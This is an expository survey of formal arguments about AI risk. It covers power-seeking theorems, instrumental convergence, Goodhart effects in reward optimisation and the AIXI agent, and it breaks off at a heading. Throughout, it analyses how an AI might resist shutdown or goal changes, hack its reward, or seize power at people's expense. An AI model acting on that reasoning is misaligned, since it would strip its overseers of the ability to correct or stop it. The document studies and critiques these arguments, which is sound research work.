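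Omohundro argued along these lines in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom gave the version that most later writers quote in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Bostrom calls an instrumental value convergent if attaining it would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations. He infers that many intelligent agents would probably pursue such values. He also defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. If that is right, we can't rely on an AI's intelligence to give it goals we would approve of.

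The usual list of convergent goals includes survival, resources, information, greater intelligence and keeping one's final goals unchanged. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, observes that many if not all of these are ways of gaining or keeping power, and much of the recent debate is about power in general.

The thesis covers a wide range of goals, but not all. An agent that cares only about the next moment has little reason to gather resources for later, and one that most wants to be switched off has no reason to resist shutdown. An agent may care about how it acts as well as the results, and a strong enough aversion to taking power would outweigh any use it had for that power. Tarsney excludes agents that are indifferent between all outcomes, since they have no goals to promote.

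Bostrom's definition moves from a claim about what is useful to agents to a claim about what they will do. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) separates these claims and adds a third, that agents will seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Forecasts of catastrophe need this third claim. Thorstad uses himself as an example. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, and he hopes to be paid every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An agent might therefore not seek power that would be useful to it, or might seek some power without wanting to take it from everyone else.

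### Three end states beyond a junction

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) use Markov decision processes (the "MDPs" of the post's title). These resemble the environment that Richens and colleagues assumed for general agents, except that some states may be impossible to leave and each state has a reward, which the agent receives whenever it is there. A discount rate between 0 and 1 sets how much a reward one step later is worth compared with the same reward now.

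In a small example, an agent can go left to an end state A, or right to a junction that leads to end states B, C and D. Once it reaches an end state, it stays there for ever. We don't know what the agent wants, so we draw each state's reward independently from the same distribution, such as the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. If the agent cares enough about the long run, only the reward of its final state matters. Each of the four end states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so there is a three in four chance that going right is best.

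The result depends on the agent's patience. An agent that cares only about the next step compares A with the junction, so going right is best only half the time.

Turner's post applies the same counting to noughts and crosses, ignoring the usual aim of the game and giving each final board a random reward. In one position, five of the six possible moves end the game at once, while the sixth can still lead to five other final boards. For an agent that cares about the long run, the sixth move has a 50% chance of being best and each of the others has a 10% chance.

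### Reassigning the rewards

Real goals don't assign value to each state independently, so Turner and colleagues replaced this assumption with a count of permutations. Suppose the rewards are 10 for A and 3, 2 and 1 for B, C and D. An agent with these rewards goes left to reach A. But only six of the 24 ways to distribute the same four rewards among the four end states put the 10 on A. In the other 18, going right is best. The count is the same for any four different numbers.

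The proof exchanges the rewards of A and B in every assignment of rewards that makes left best. Each exchange produces an assignment that makes right best, and different assignments stay different after the exchange. The permutations of the rewards that favour left can therefore never outnumber those that favour right. The argument works in any environment where the possibilities after going right include a relabelled copy of those after going left. If the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, it is enough to compare the end states and repeating cycles that it can still reach after each choice.

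Shutdown is the most important application. Suppose we represent it as a single state that the agent can't leave, while staying on gives access to many other final states. Then most permutations of any reward function favour staying on. In Pac-Man, touching a ghost leads to one "game over" screen, while a living player can reach thousands of other cycles. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghosts, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real score.

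"Most" here means most permutations, each counted once, not most of the AIs that people will build. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some permutations may be much more likely than others in practice.

### What "power" means in the theorem

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there on average, across many possible goals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[V(s) − R(s)].

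Here γ is the discount rate, R(s) is the reward of state s, and V(s) is the highest discounted total reward the agent can get starting from s. E is the average over the distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't affect where it already is, and the factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, end state A has a power of 1/2, because an agent there can only get A's reward, which averages 1/2. The junction has a power of 3/4, which is the average of the highest of three draws.

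By this definition, an action can seek more power and still be the worse choice for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues describe an environment where one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the second action is best for two thirds of reward functions. The same numbers can arise when a motorway leads to three towns and a local road reaches two of them sooner. The motorway offers more destinations, but most travellers should take the local road.

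The definition of power also assumes that the agent plays perfectly. Someone could in principle pick the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that they have the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues give the example of an agent with an astronomical number of possible actions and two routes. The first route leads to two end states, with half the actions going to each. The second leads to three end states, but two of them can each be reached by only one action. A perfect agent has more power on the second route. An agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find the two rare actions, so in practice it has more options on the first. The two agents would gain power by taking different routes, so the transfer premise fails here even though both respond to the same incentive.

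### Taking resources from a region

The junction example doesn't include resources, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares had already modelled them directly in theorems that Thorstad restates. In their model, the universe consists of separate regions, and the agent's total utility is the sum of its utilities for the state of each region. At every step, the agent distributes resources among the regions and acts in them. A "cheap lunch" is a way of acting in a region that always returns at least the resources invested and sometimes returns more.

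If the agent doesn't care what happens in a region, it loses nothing by taking a cheap lunch there. If the resources gained would let it do better elsewhere, every optimal strategy extracts resources from that region, by this cheap lunch or some better method. This also holds for a region the agent cares about, as long as it can gain more elsewhere than it could possibly lose there.

They illustrate this with a universe made of bits. A 1 is valuable, a 0 is spent and an X is ruined. Turning a 1 into an X releases one unit of energy, which can turn a 0 into a 1 in any region. Suppose the agent gives a weight of 1 to the region where people live and 3 to another region. For every 1 it ruins in the people's region, it loses 1 unit of value per step there and gains 3 per step in the other region, so it continues until it runs out of 1s to ruin or 0s to turn into 1s.

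Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that anyone who expects an indifferent superintelligence to leave people alone has to argue that our resources wouldn't be worth the effort of taking them. Thorstad finds this plausible but unsurprising. He gives the example that he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them every morning. He also points out that the agent's designers presumably choose how much weight it gives each region. If they gave the human region a weight of 5, the agent would drain the other region to improve ours.

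Benson-Tilsen and Soares anticipate this and argue that we probably wouldn't like the result even then, because human preferences are complicated and the agent pushes every region to an extreme. This may be true, but as Thorstad says, the theorems don't prove it. They do prove that an agent's moderate concern for people isn't enough to protect them if the agent has a better use for what they have.

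### Agents that are not optimal

In a follow-up that Thorstad discusses, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extend the argument to "retargetable" decision-makers. Roughly, these are agents that can be steered towards different outcomes by changing a setting, such as the reward function. They don't have to be optimal. In the junction example, an agent that always picks the second-best end state will still go right three times in four, as will one that always picks the worst. An agent that goes left whatever its rewards are isn't retargetable in this way, so the counting argument doesn't apply to it.

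Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training is retargetable too. Different rewards would instil different internal goals, much as a person's priorities would change if different activities became rewarding, and most reward settings would then produce power-seeking agents. Thorstad replies that this goes well beyond the theorem and needs its own argument. He is right, because it is an empirical question whether training responds to rewards as symmetrically as the theorem's counting argument requires.

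Another follow-up, by Krakovna and Kramar (2023), concerns trained agents, and Thorstad groups it with the results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Such an argument might work by counting only the goals that fit an agent's training. Suppose training has settled how much the agent values every end state it encountered, and the best of these is worth 0.8. The agent now has to choose for the first time between shutting down and staying on. If the value it places on shutdown is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, it will stay on four times in five. Training has removed most of the uncertainty about the agent's goals, but the bias towards staying on remains. Developers could have settled the value of shutdown too, though, by including it in the training.

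### When to expect power-seeking by default

Tarsney looks for a result that doesn't depend on rewards, regions or an infinite future. His agent maximises expected utility in a finite tree of choices and chance events, where each path ends in an outcome. To represent our ignorance of the agent's goals, he draws its utility function at random, under three conditions: no outcome is favoured in advance, no utility function is ruled out, and the agent is almost certain to prefer some outcomes to others. By his definition, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes.

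In the simplest case, one position allows every lottery that another does and at least one more. Tarsney proves that a random agent is more likely than not to choose the first position. This choice isn't certain, because the extra lottery may be of no use to the agent, which then picks between the two positions at random.

The result is stronger when a position extends the agent's abilities in every direction, as more money might if it raised the chance of success at any goal. A random agent will then choose the more powerful position with probability 1, and will accept some small risk of a bad outcome to reach it. Tarsney takes this as partial support for the items on Bostrom's list. An agent that survives can usually get whatever would have happened if it had died, simply by doing nothing, and it can also bring about many other outcomes. An agent that receives free information can ignore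 it, so having the information doesn't reduce its options.

Real choices are rarely this simple, because most actions close off some possibilities while opening others. Tarsney proves that in such cases no general ranking of positions by power can predict what a random agent will do. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine with a probability of 1/9 each. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving the other nine at 1/12 each.

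| Agent | Expected utility if it can rule out one outcome | Expected utility if it can raise one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome is worth 0 and the rest are worth 1 | 1 | 11/12 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0 | 1/9 | 1/4 |

The first agent wants to avoid its worst case, while the second wants a chance at its best. We can't predict which position an AI would choose without knowing something about its goals, and the argument was meant to work without that knowledge.

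This problem shrinks as the available power grows. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, and no expected utility maximiser would prefer another position to it. Because expected utility changes gradually as an agent's options change, near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects convergence to be a good guide to AIs that have a realistic chance of controlling nearly everything, unless their prospects without power are already very good or trying to gain it would badly set back their goals. It may be a poor guide to AIs in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't hope for anything close to absolute power and pursuing it is risky.

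### How strong the bias is

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* also starts with randomly chosen desires, and finds that rationality biases agents towards leaving less to chance and preserving their present desires. Thorstad, describing the same results, adds that agents tend to keep their options open. According to Tarsney, Gallow doesn't count power-seeking among the convergent goals.

The junction example gives an idea of how easily risk can outweigh a bias of this kind. Suppose the attempt to reach the junction succeeds with probability q and otherwise leaves the agent with a reward of 0 for ever. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1 and n end states beyond the junction, the attempt is worthwhile for a share

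q · n / (n + 1)

of reward functions. With three end states and even odds, the share is 37.5%. With a million end states it is still just under 50%, because an agent that expects to be fairly content with A has no reason to gamble, however many alternatives there are. But if every agent wants exactly one of the end states and cares nothing for the rest, the share is n/(n + 1) at any odds above zero. The strength of the bias therefore depends heavily on how hard the agent is to please. Tarsney notes that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligence would seek power should worry us a great deal, and that the number most worth knowing is how often an agent would try when it is likely to fail and failure is expensive.

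Whether most agents would want to keep their goals unchanged is also disputed. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that abandoning a goal isn't a failure to take the means to it. A paperclip-maker that starts to prefer staples tomorrow can make staples from then on without any failure of means-end reasoning. This seems right about the agent tomorrow, but today it can foresee that the change will mean fewer paperclips. If it chooses by expected paperclips over the whole future, it has a reason to prevent the change. The theorems assume that agents choose this way, and Tarsney states the assumption openly. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises the related difficulty that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to promote a goal, and raising the probability of achieving it is only one candidate.

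### From seeking power to taking it from people

Humans appear in these results only in the label on one region of the bit universe. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources to the detriment of others, and they write that they don't yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers anyone else.

Power in the theorems' sense isn't always scarce. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want mushrooms and green peppers, though any of them could change the order by asking because the others would defer. They all have absolute power over the pizza at once. Power becomes scarce when agents want different things and won't give way, because an agent can then be sure of getting what it wants only if the others can't stop it.

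John Wentworth's review of Turner's post says the theorems can't represent two agents competing for the same thing, or leaving each other alone, because they treat the whole world as one indivisible state. Turner agreed with this criticism. Wentworth uses a strategy video game to suggest what a theory of this conflict would need. Players can build, move and destroy many units, but what they can do much later depends mainly on a few totals, such as how much gold they have. Any player who wants to influence the distant future will compete for those few quantities, whatever they plan to do with them. If the real world resembles the game, conflict over resources is likely even between agents whose goals are unrelated, though this is still an intuition that nobody in the exchange proved.

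Wanting power is also a matter of degree. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to the idea that AIs might want power, but not strongly enough to seek human extinction. They compare AIs to states, which seek power without destroying every competitor, perhaps because they value foreigners' welfare at least a little. Gallow argues that even a preference for keeping options open might count against disempowering people, since doing so would leave the AI with fewer others to interact with. This safeguard is weaker than it looks, because the AI could still interact with people it had disempowered.

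Thorstad's broader complaint, which he calls the wise fool problem, is that the models describe agents clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to consider the reasons against doing so, even though existing AI systems can already reproduce many human moral judgements. He accepts that a defender could reply that an agent can understand a moral reason without being moved by it. In the models, an agent that is moved by moral reasons simply has a particular kind of reward function. The objection therefore depends on whether such reward functions are as rare among real AIs as they are among permutations.

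### Goals that nobody draws at random

Developers don't choose rewards at random. Thorstad compares the permutation argument to reasoning about a man who could help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most permutations of the correct moral values tell him not to help, but we wouldn't conclude that a fairly decent man is likely to harm her. Turner and colleagues concede that designers try to specify good rewards, but reply that rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to find. They need a separate argument for that difficulty, because the theorem holds however easy or hard such rewards are to find.

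Thorstad's other test changes how we count states, by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of states that the agent can move between but never leave, in which it does something harmless such as counting sheep. If four such states replace the single state A in the junction example, four of the seven end states are on the left, and the best policy goes left 57% of the time. With a large enough Dreamland, nearly every random agent would go there. If this would work on a real AI, developers have a simple remedy for resistance to shutdown. If it wouldn't, because a sensible agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much alike, then we can't infer anything from the fact that shutdown was originally one state.

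Defenders of the theorem could say that the futures outside Dreamland differ in things that goals are likely to be about, such as the number of paperclips, whereas nobody would give an AI a goal about which sheep it had reached. This is a good answer, but like the coherence arguments, it relies on knowing which goals AIs will have.

Turner has since become one of the harshest critics of this application of his work. In May 2023 he added a note to his post calling it "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He thinks the post gives a badly unrealistic picture of what reward does in training, because a trained agent doesn't necessarily try to maximise the reward function it was trained on. Turner and colleagues also updated the paper to warn that optimal policies can be "qualitatively divorced" from those that real systems learn.

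Training isn't random, but it could make power-seeking either more or less likely. Developers who reward an AI for finishing long and difficult projects select for patience and for outcomes that are hard to achieve, and in the examples above these features make extra options worth having. Developers who penalise deception or resistance to shutdown push against power-seeking. Which pressure is stronger depends on what training rewards, so counting possible goals can't settle it. Finding out requires experiments on trained models and the study of incidents such as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

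## What strong optimisation does to an imperfect measure

Developers can't directly reward an AI for being good, so they reward it for something they can score, such as a human judge's rating of its answer. A score that only partly tracks what they want is an imperfect measure. According to the limiting argument from optimisation, anyone who optimises an imperfect measure hard enough will lose what they wanted from it. The pressure premise is easy to accept here, since developers compete for high scores and keep adding computing power. The claim about the ideal case is more doubtful, because optimising a measure to its limit can produce a large gain, no gain or a disaster, depending on how the measure goes wrong.

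### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

The argument is popularly called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. A basketball coach who selects for height to get good players could run into all four.

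- Regressional: selecting for a high score also selects for errors in the score. The tallest applicant is probably a good player, but not as good as their height suggests.
- Extremal: very high scores occur in unusual conditions, where the old relationship fails. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal: someone raises the score in a way that doesn't affect the goal. Putting the team in platform shoes makes them taller and worse at basketball.
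- Adversarial: someone with different goals exploits the measure. Applicants who know the coach's rule might pile up their hair before the measurement.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example of how causal effects can also arise with language models. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a program trained to score answers may learn to give longer ones higher scores. Selecting for high scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

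*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional effects to interpolation and extremal effects to extrapolation. Extremal effects are harder to anticipate because the system's behaviour changes sharply as optimisation increases. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that regressional effects don't seem to be what Goodhart's law was originally about. This matters for the limiting argument because every inexact measure has regressional effects, but they can be fairly harmless on their own.

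### The best of 1,000 candidates

Suppose a developer generates 1,000 candidate answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score is the answer's true value plus an error. The value and the error are independent, and both are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The winner scores about 4.6 on average. True value and error vary equally, so on average each contributes half of a high score, and the winner's true value is only about 2.3. Choosing by score still helps, since an answer picked at random has an average true value of 0, and even a developer who could see the true values would get only 3.2.

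The outcome changes if the errors have heavy tails, meaning the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose an error is equally likely to be positive or negative, and its size is at least 1 and exceeds x with probability 1/x². One candidate in 100 then has an error of size above 10, and one in 10,000 has an error of size above 100. The table gives approximate averages for the winner.

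| Candidates | Score, normal errors | True value, normal errors | Score, heavy-tailed errors | True value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 13 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 40 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 1,250 | 0.004 |

With normal errors, a high score most likely combines a fairly high true value with a fairly large error. A score of 4.6 is about 200 times as likely to consist of a true value of 2.3 and an error of 2.3 as of a true value of 0 and an error of 4.6. With heavy-tailed errors, a score of 40 almost never includes a true value of 20, because true values that high practically never occur, but about one candidate in 3,200 has an error above 40. The candidate with the highest score is therefore the one with the largest error, and its true value is close to that of a candidate picked at random.

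Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this more generally. They consider all candidates that score above a threshold and let the threshold rise. If the errors are independent of true value and have sufficiently heavier tails than true value does, the average true value of these candidates falls back to the average for all candidates. If the errors have light enough tails and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of these candidates grows without limit.

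How selective a developer can safely be therefore depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives rough thresholds based on the overall correlation between the measure and the goal. With a correlation of 0.99 and normally distributed errors, the measure remains informative until the developer selects roughly the top one in 50 billion. With errors that follow a power law, as in the heavy-tailed example, selecting fewer than the top 14% can be counterproductive.

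### Measuring optimisation pressure

Counting candidates doesn't work as a measure of pressure when developers train a model instead of picking from its answers. Researchers therefore often use the KL divergence, which measures how far optimisation has moved a model from its starting point. If Q gives the original probability of each answer and P the new one, then

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x)/Q(x)),

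in units called nats. Many papers state that taking the best of n answers produces a divergence of exactly ln n − (n − 1)/n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show that this is only an upper bound. Suppose a model answers yes or no with equal probability and the developer prefers yes. However many answers the developer samples, the best that selection can do is make yes certain, which is a divergence of ln 2, or about 0.7 nats.

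The bound is close to exact when the model is unlikely to give the same answer twice. It is about 5.9 nats for 1,000 candidates and about 12.8 for a million. The bound is exact in the table, where ties have zero probability, so the same 5.9 nats of pressure gives a true value of 2.3 with normal errors and 0.1 with heavy-tailed ones.

Developers also use the KL divergence as a safeguard in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a reward model to predict people's ratings, then train a language model to get high rewards, with a penalty for diverging from its original behaviour. They hope the penalty will keep the language model's answers close to the kind the reward model can judge.

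Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty can't guarantee this when rewards have heavy tails. With the errors from the example, a model would initially give an answer with an error above one million once in two trillion times. Raising that probability to one in 100,000 would increase its average reward by about 20 while adding less than 0.0002 nats of KL divergence. The model would give its usual answers the other 99,999 times, so it would be hardly any more useful than before.

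*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) instead uses a penalty based on the Rényi divergence, a family of measures that can give more weight to large increases in probability. For the same change, the Rényi divergence of order two is about 5.3 nats.

Training would not necessarily find such a policy. Kwa and colleagues think that, with an ordinary KL penalty, reward and divergence are more likely to grow together, which might still improve the model. Developers can also prevent the problem by capping the reward, but this can distort the goal if true values can exceed the cap. For example, the reward of an agent that trades shares would not reflect enormous gains or losses beyond the cap.

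The evidence on reward models is mildly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues examined two open-source models and found that their rewards mostly looked light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds* reports that common open-source reward models often look roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts, so its experiments created heavy tails artificially. Light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove it. Future systems may also learn from other sources of reward.

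### Errors that depend on true value

Light tails aren't enough if the errors depend on true value. Suppose a teacher marks very good and very bad essays perfectly but marks middling ones erratically. True values follow the same normal distribution as before. Essays with true values between −1 and 1 get normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and the rest get none. About one essay in a billion deserves a mark above 6, while about one in 1,000 is a middling essay that gets such a mark by luck. Nearly every essay with a very high mark is therefore middling, even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. (Kwa and colleagues, who give this example in abstract form, put the limiting true value at 0. It should be 1, because essays at the top of the middling range need the least luck.)

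They suspect that some kind of dependence explains why *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that true quality falls under strong optimisation, even though reward models look light-tailed.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out how much of a very high score is real when true value and error are both normal but may be correlated. The share is

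(a + c) / (a + b + 2c),

where a is the variance of true value, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. In the first example, a and b are 1 and c is 0, so the share is one half. Whenever true value varies more than the error, the share is positive and stronger selection keeps producing better candidates. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this "benign", although the score becomes less and less useful for telling the top candidates apart.

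The condition on the variances is important. If a is 1, b is 4 and c is −1.5, the formula gives −1/4, so true value falls by a quarter of a point on average for each extra point of score. This could happen if, among job applicants, the least able exaggerated the most and exaggeration varied more than ability.

Heavier tails aren't always worse, either. In another of their examples, candidates have an average true value of 1, the lowest possible value is 0, and the worst candidates tend to have the largest errors. If the probability of an error above x is 1/x², candidates that score above 100 have an average true value of about 0.0001. With a lighter tail, where the probability is 1/x³, their average is about 0.000001, because errors that large then come only from even worse candidates.

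### What the measure leaves out

A measure with no random error can still fail if it omits something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a content recommender that affects four things: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The designers value the sum of all four, but their measure includes only the first two. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100.

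Suppose revenue and quality each start at 1, and diversity and well-being each start at 7, for a total of 16. As the recommender shifts resources towards revenue and quality, the two it measures, the total rises to 20, when all four are at 5. But revenue and quality then add up to only 10 and can go higher, so the recommender continues until they are both about 7.1 and the other two are at 0. The total is then about 14.1, lower than at the start.

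Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a stronger result, that optimising any fixed measure of this kind eventually makes people as badly off as you like. The theorem requires:

- People always prefer more of each attribute, and the measure rewards more of each attribute it includes.
- Attributes compete for limited resources.
- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. This typically holds when each attribute matters less, or costs more, as it increases.
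- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough to do the damage.
- The AI eventually pushes the measure as high as it can go.

The recommender's loss is small because diversity and well-being never fall below 0 in the example.

The theorem also suggests two remedies. If the AI can keep every omitted attribute fixed, any gain on a suitable measure is a real gain. The designers can also keep updating the measure to include whichever attributes currently matter most relative to the resources they use, provided the AI wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the designers to react. In the example, they would change the measure or stop when all four attributes reached 5. The second remedy requires the AI to accept changes to its goal, which it would have an instrumental reason to resist.

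A measure can also fail by including something it shouldn't. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small reward for an instrumental goal can cause severe misalignment. Suppose each project a laboratory finishes is worth 100 points and takes 100 months. If the measure also gives 5 points for every month the laboratory has a grant, the highest-scoring policy may be to keep the grant for ever and never finish a project, because this earns 5 points a month while finishing projects earns 1.

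### Whether to limit optimisation

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, use results like these to argue for a principled limit on the optimisation of general-purpose AI. A trained model never meets its objective exactly, because its size, data and training time are limited, and no written objective captures everything its developers want. Some discrepancy from the true goal is therefore inevitable. Because nobody can write that goal down, nobody can measure the tails of the discrepancy or tell in advance when more optimisation will become harmful. Maier and colleagues consider harm a plausible default, because the discrepancy can grow in any of the many directions the objective leaves open. They also expect highly optimised agents to resist correction, and propose that developers stop training early or restrict their models' capacity.

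*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) supports part of this. It proves that a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a measure will cause a catastrophe unless the measure contains an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. An agent with sufficiently limited capabilities can still improve on the present state with a suitable measure.

But an inevitable discrepancy isn't necessarily harmful. In the first example, every candidate has an error, yet more selection still helps at every level of pressure. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the results they cite hold only for particular families of distributions. Uncertainty about the tails is a good reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that they are heavy. It also creates a problem for Maier and colleagues' proposal, because developers who don't know where the breaking point is can't be sure that a given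 limit comes before it.

Developers may detect some failures as they happen by keeping a second measure out of the optimisation. If its errors are small and independent of the first measure's, the winner in the heavy-tailed example will average 40 on the first and about 0.1 on the second. This check won't reveal a feature that both measures omit. Maier and colleagues therefore have a stronger argument when they point to everything an objective leaves unspecified than when they infer harm from unknown tails. Even then, the harm depends on whether the omitted features compete with the measured ones and how far they can fall. Stronger optimisation brings a system closer to its endpoint, but whether that endpoint is good depends on the measure's errors and omissions.

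## Whether what holds of an ideal agent holds of a limited one

Training and competition can push an AI system towards an ideal case, but no real system reaches it, because real machines have finite memory and must act before they have considered everything. Limiting arguments therefore rely on the transfer premise, that what holds of the ideal agent also holds of a limited one, and this is true of only some properties. Sometimes even the ideal agent lacks the property that people wanted to transfer.

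### How AIXI chooses

AIXI, Hutter's agent with unlimited computing power, is the most complete ideal case in use. Arbital's *AIXI* compares it to the perfect rolling sphere in a physics exercise, which is unrealistic but which we have to understand before anything more complicated.

The agent and its environment take turns. At step k the agent chooses an action aₖ, and the environment returns a percept eₖ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₖ. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007) defines AIXI's choice by a formula that, in slightly simplified notation, is

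aₖ = argmax Σ max Σ … max Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) · ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ).

The last step is m. The maxima run over the agent's actions from aₖ to aₘ, and the sums run over the percepts that might follow each action. This is the same backward reasoning that Shannon used for chess, except that AIXI averages over what the environment might do instead of assuming an opponent's best reply. The weight ξ says how likely a series of percepts is, given the actions:

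ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)).

This sum covers every program q that outputs those percepts when it receives those actions, and ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. Each program is a hypothesis about how the world works. A program drops out of the sum once it fails to reproduce the percepts AIXI has received. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so AIXI favours simple explanations.

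Suppose only two programs fit everything AIXI has observed so far, one 10 bits long and the other 12. AIXI assigns the shorter one four times the probability of the longer one, so the probabilities are 80% and 20%. Pressing a red button brings a reward of 10 if the shorter program is right and 0 if it isn't, while pressing a blue button brings 6 either way. With one step left, AIXI presses red, because its expected reward is 8. With more steps left, AIXI's formula also includes the value of what it would learn from pressing red, since a reward of 0 would rule out the shorter program.

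The programs run on a universal machine, a computer that can run any program. The choice of machine, like the choice of a programming language, determines which hypotheses are short. Nobody can compute AIXI's choices exactly, because no procedure can identify every program that fits the data.

Hutter expects AIXI to be universally optimal, meaning that no other program could solve problems or learn significantly faster. Arbital claims that, to a first approximation, AIXI could solve every ordinary problem that a human or an intergalactic civilisation could. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) says that AIXI would arguably seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever form of reward they gave it. An agent that cares only about a reward signal has a reason to take control of whatever sends the signal. If a superintelligence trained by reinforcement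 learning resembles AIXI, it would have the same reason.

### Strong guarantees for prediction, weak ones for action

AIXI predicts as well as its reputation suggests. Ray Solomonoff, who invented its weighting by program length, proved a limit on the method's total error when it forecasts a series of 0s and 1s. If the shortest program that generates the true probabilities is 1,000 bits long, the expected squared errors add up to at most about 350, plus a constant, no matter how many forecasts it makes, so the average squared error over a million forecasts is tiny.

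No similar limit exists for an agent that acts. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* illustrates this with two worlds in which the first action fixes every later reward. In one, action 1 leads to a reward of 1 for ever and action 0 to a reward of 0 for ever. In the other, the effects are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in will get 0 for ever in one of them, however intelligent it is.

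Another example works like a combination lock. If one code in a million is correct, any agent may have to try 999,999 wrong ones. Yet the code can be specified in about 20 bits, and a predictor's total squared error in a world that simple would be only about 7. Hutter therefore uses a weaker standard, Pareto optimality, and proves that AIXI meets it. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one.

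### When the choice of machine decides the behaviour

Changing the universal machine makes little difference to prediction, because it alters the total error by at most a constant. But it can change AIXI's actions completely, as Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*.

They start with any policy that a computer could carry out, such as always doing nothing. They then describe a world that behaves exactly as AIXI would ordinarily expect, except that once AIXI departs from this policy, every reward is 0. On a suitable universal machine, AIXI gives this world 100 times the weight of its ordinary beliefs. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, AIXI expects departing from the policy to bring less than 0.01 on average. It will therefore do nothing for as long as it expects doing nothing to bring more than 0.01.

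Experience doesn't correct the mistake, because the punishing world and the ordinary one would give AIXI the same percepts as long as it obeys. Leike and Hutter call this the dogmatic prior, a prior being the weights an agent gives its hypotheses before it has any evidence. If a dogmatic AIXI were rewarded for predicting a series of bits, it might get only every third one right, while an agent that guessed at random would get half.

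The bad machine can also closely resemble a good one. Any program for the original machine runs on the bad one with only seven extra bits. Translating in the other direction takes a description of the original machine and the dogmatic policy, and that description can be short if the policy is simple.

A second construction makes AIXI indifferent to what it does. If AIXI has a fixed lifetime, some universal machine scrambles its actions with a random key throughout, so AIXI expects the same percepts whichever actions it chooses, and every policy has the same expected reward.

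Leike and Hutter regard both machines as unnatural, and no engineer would choose them. But nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Requiring it to have a short translation to some reference machine leaves open how to choose the reference machine. The results also apply to other agents that learn from rewards by updating a prior, if someone can choose the prior freely. But if every mistake is reversible and such an agent looks far enough ahead, its performance approaches the best possible. A threat of eternal punishment also has no effect on an agent that cares only about its next reward.

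### Why no policy is dominated

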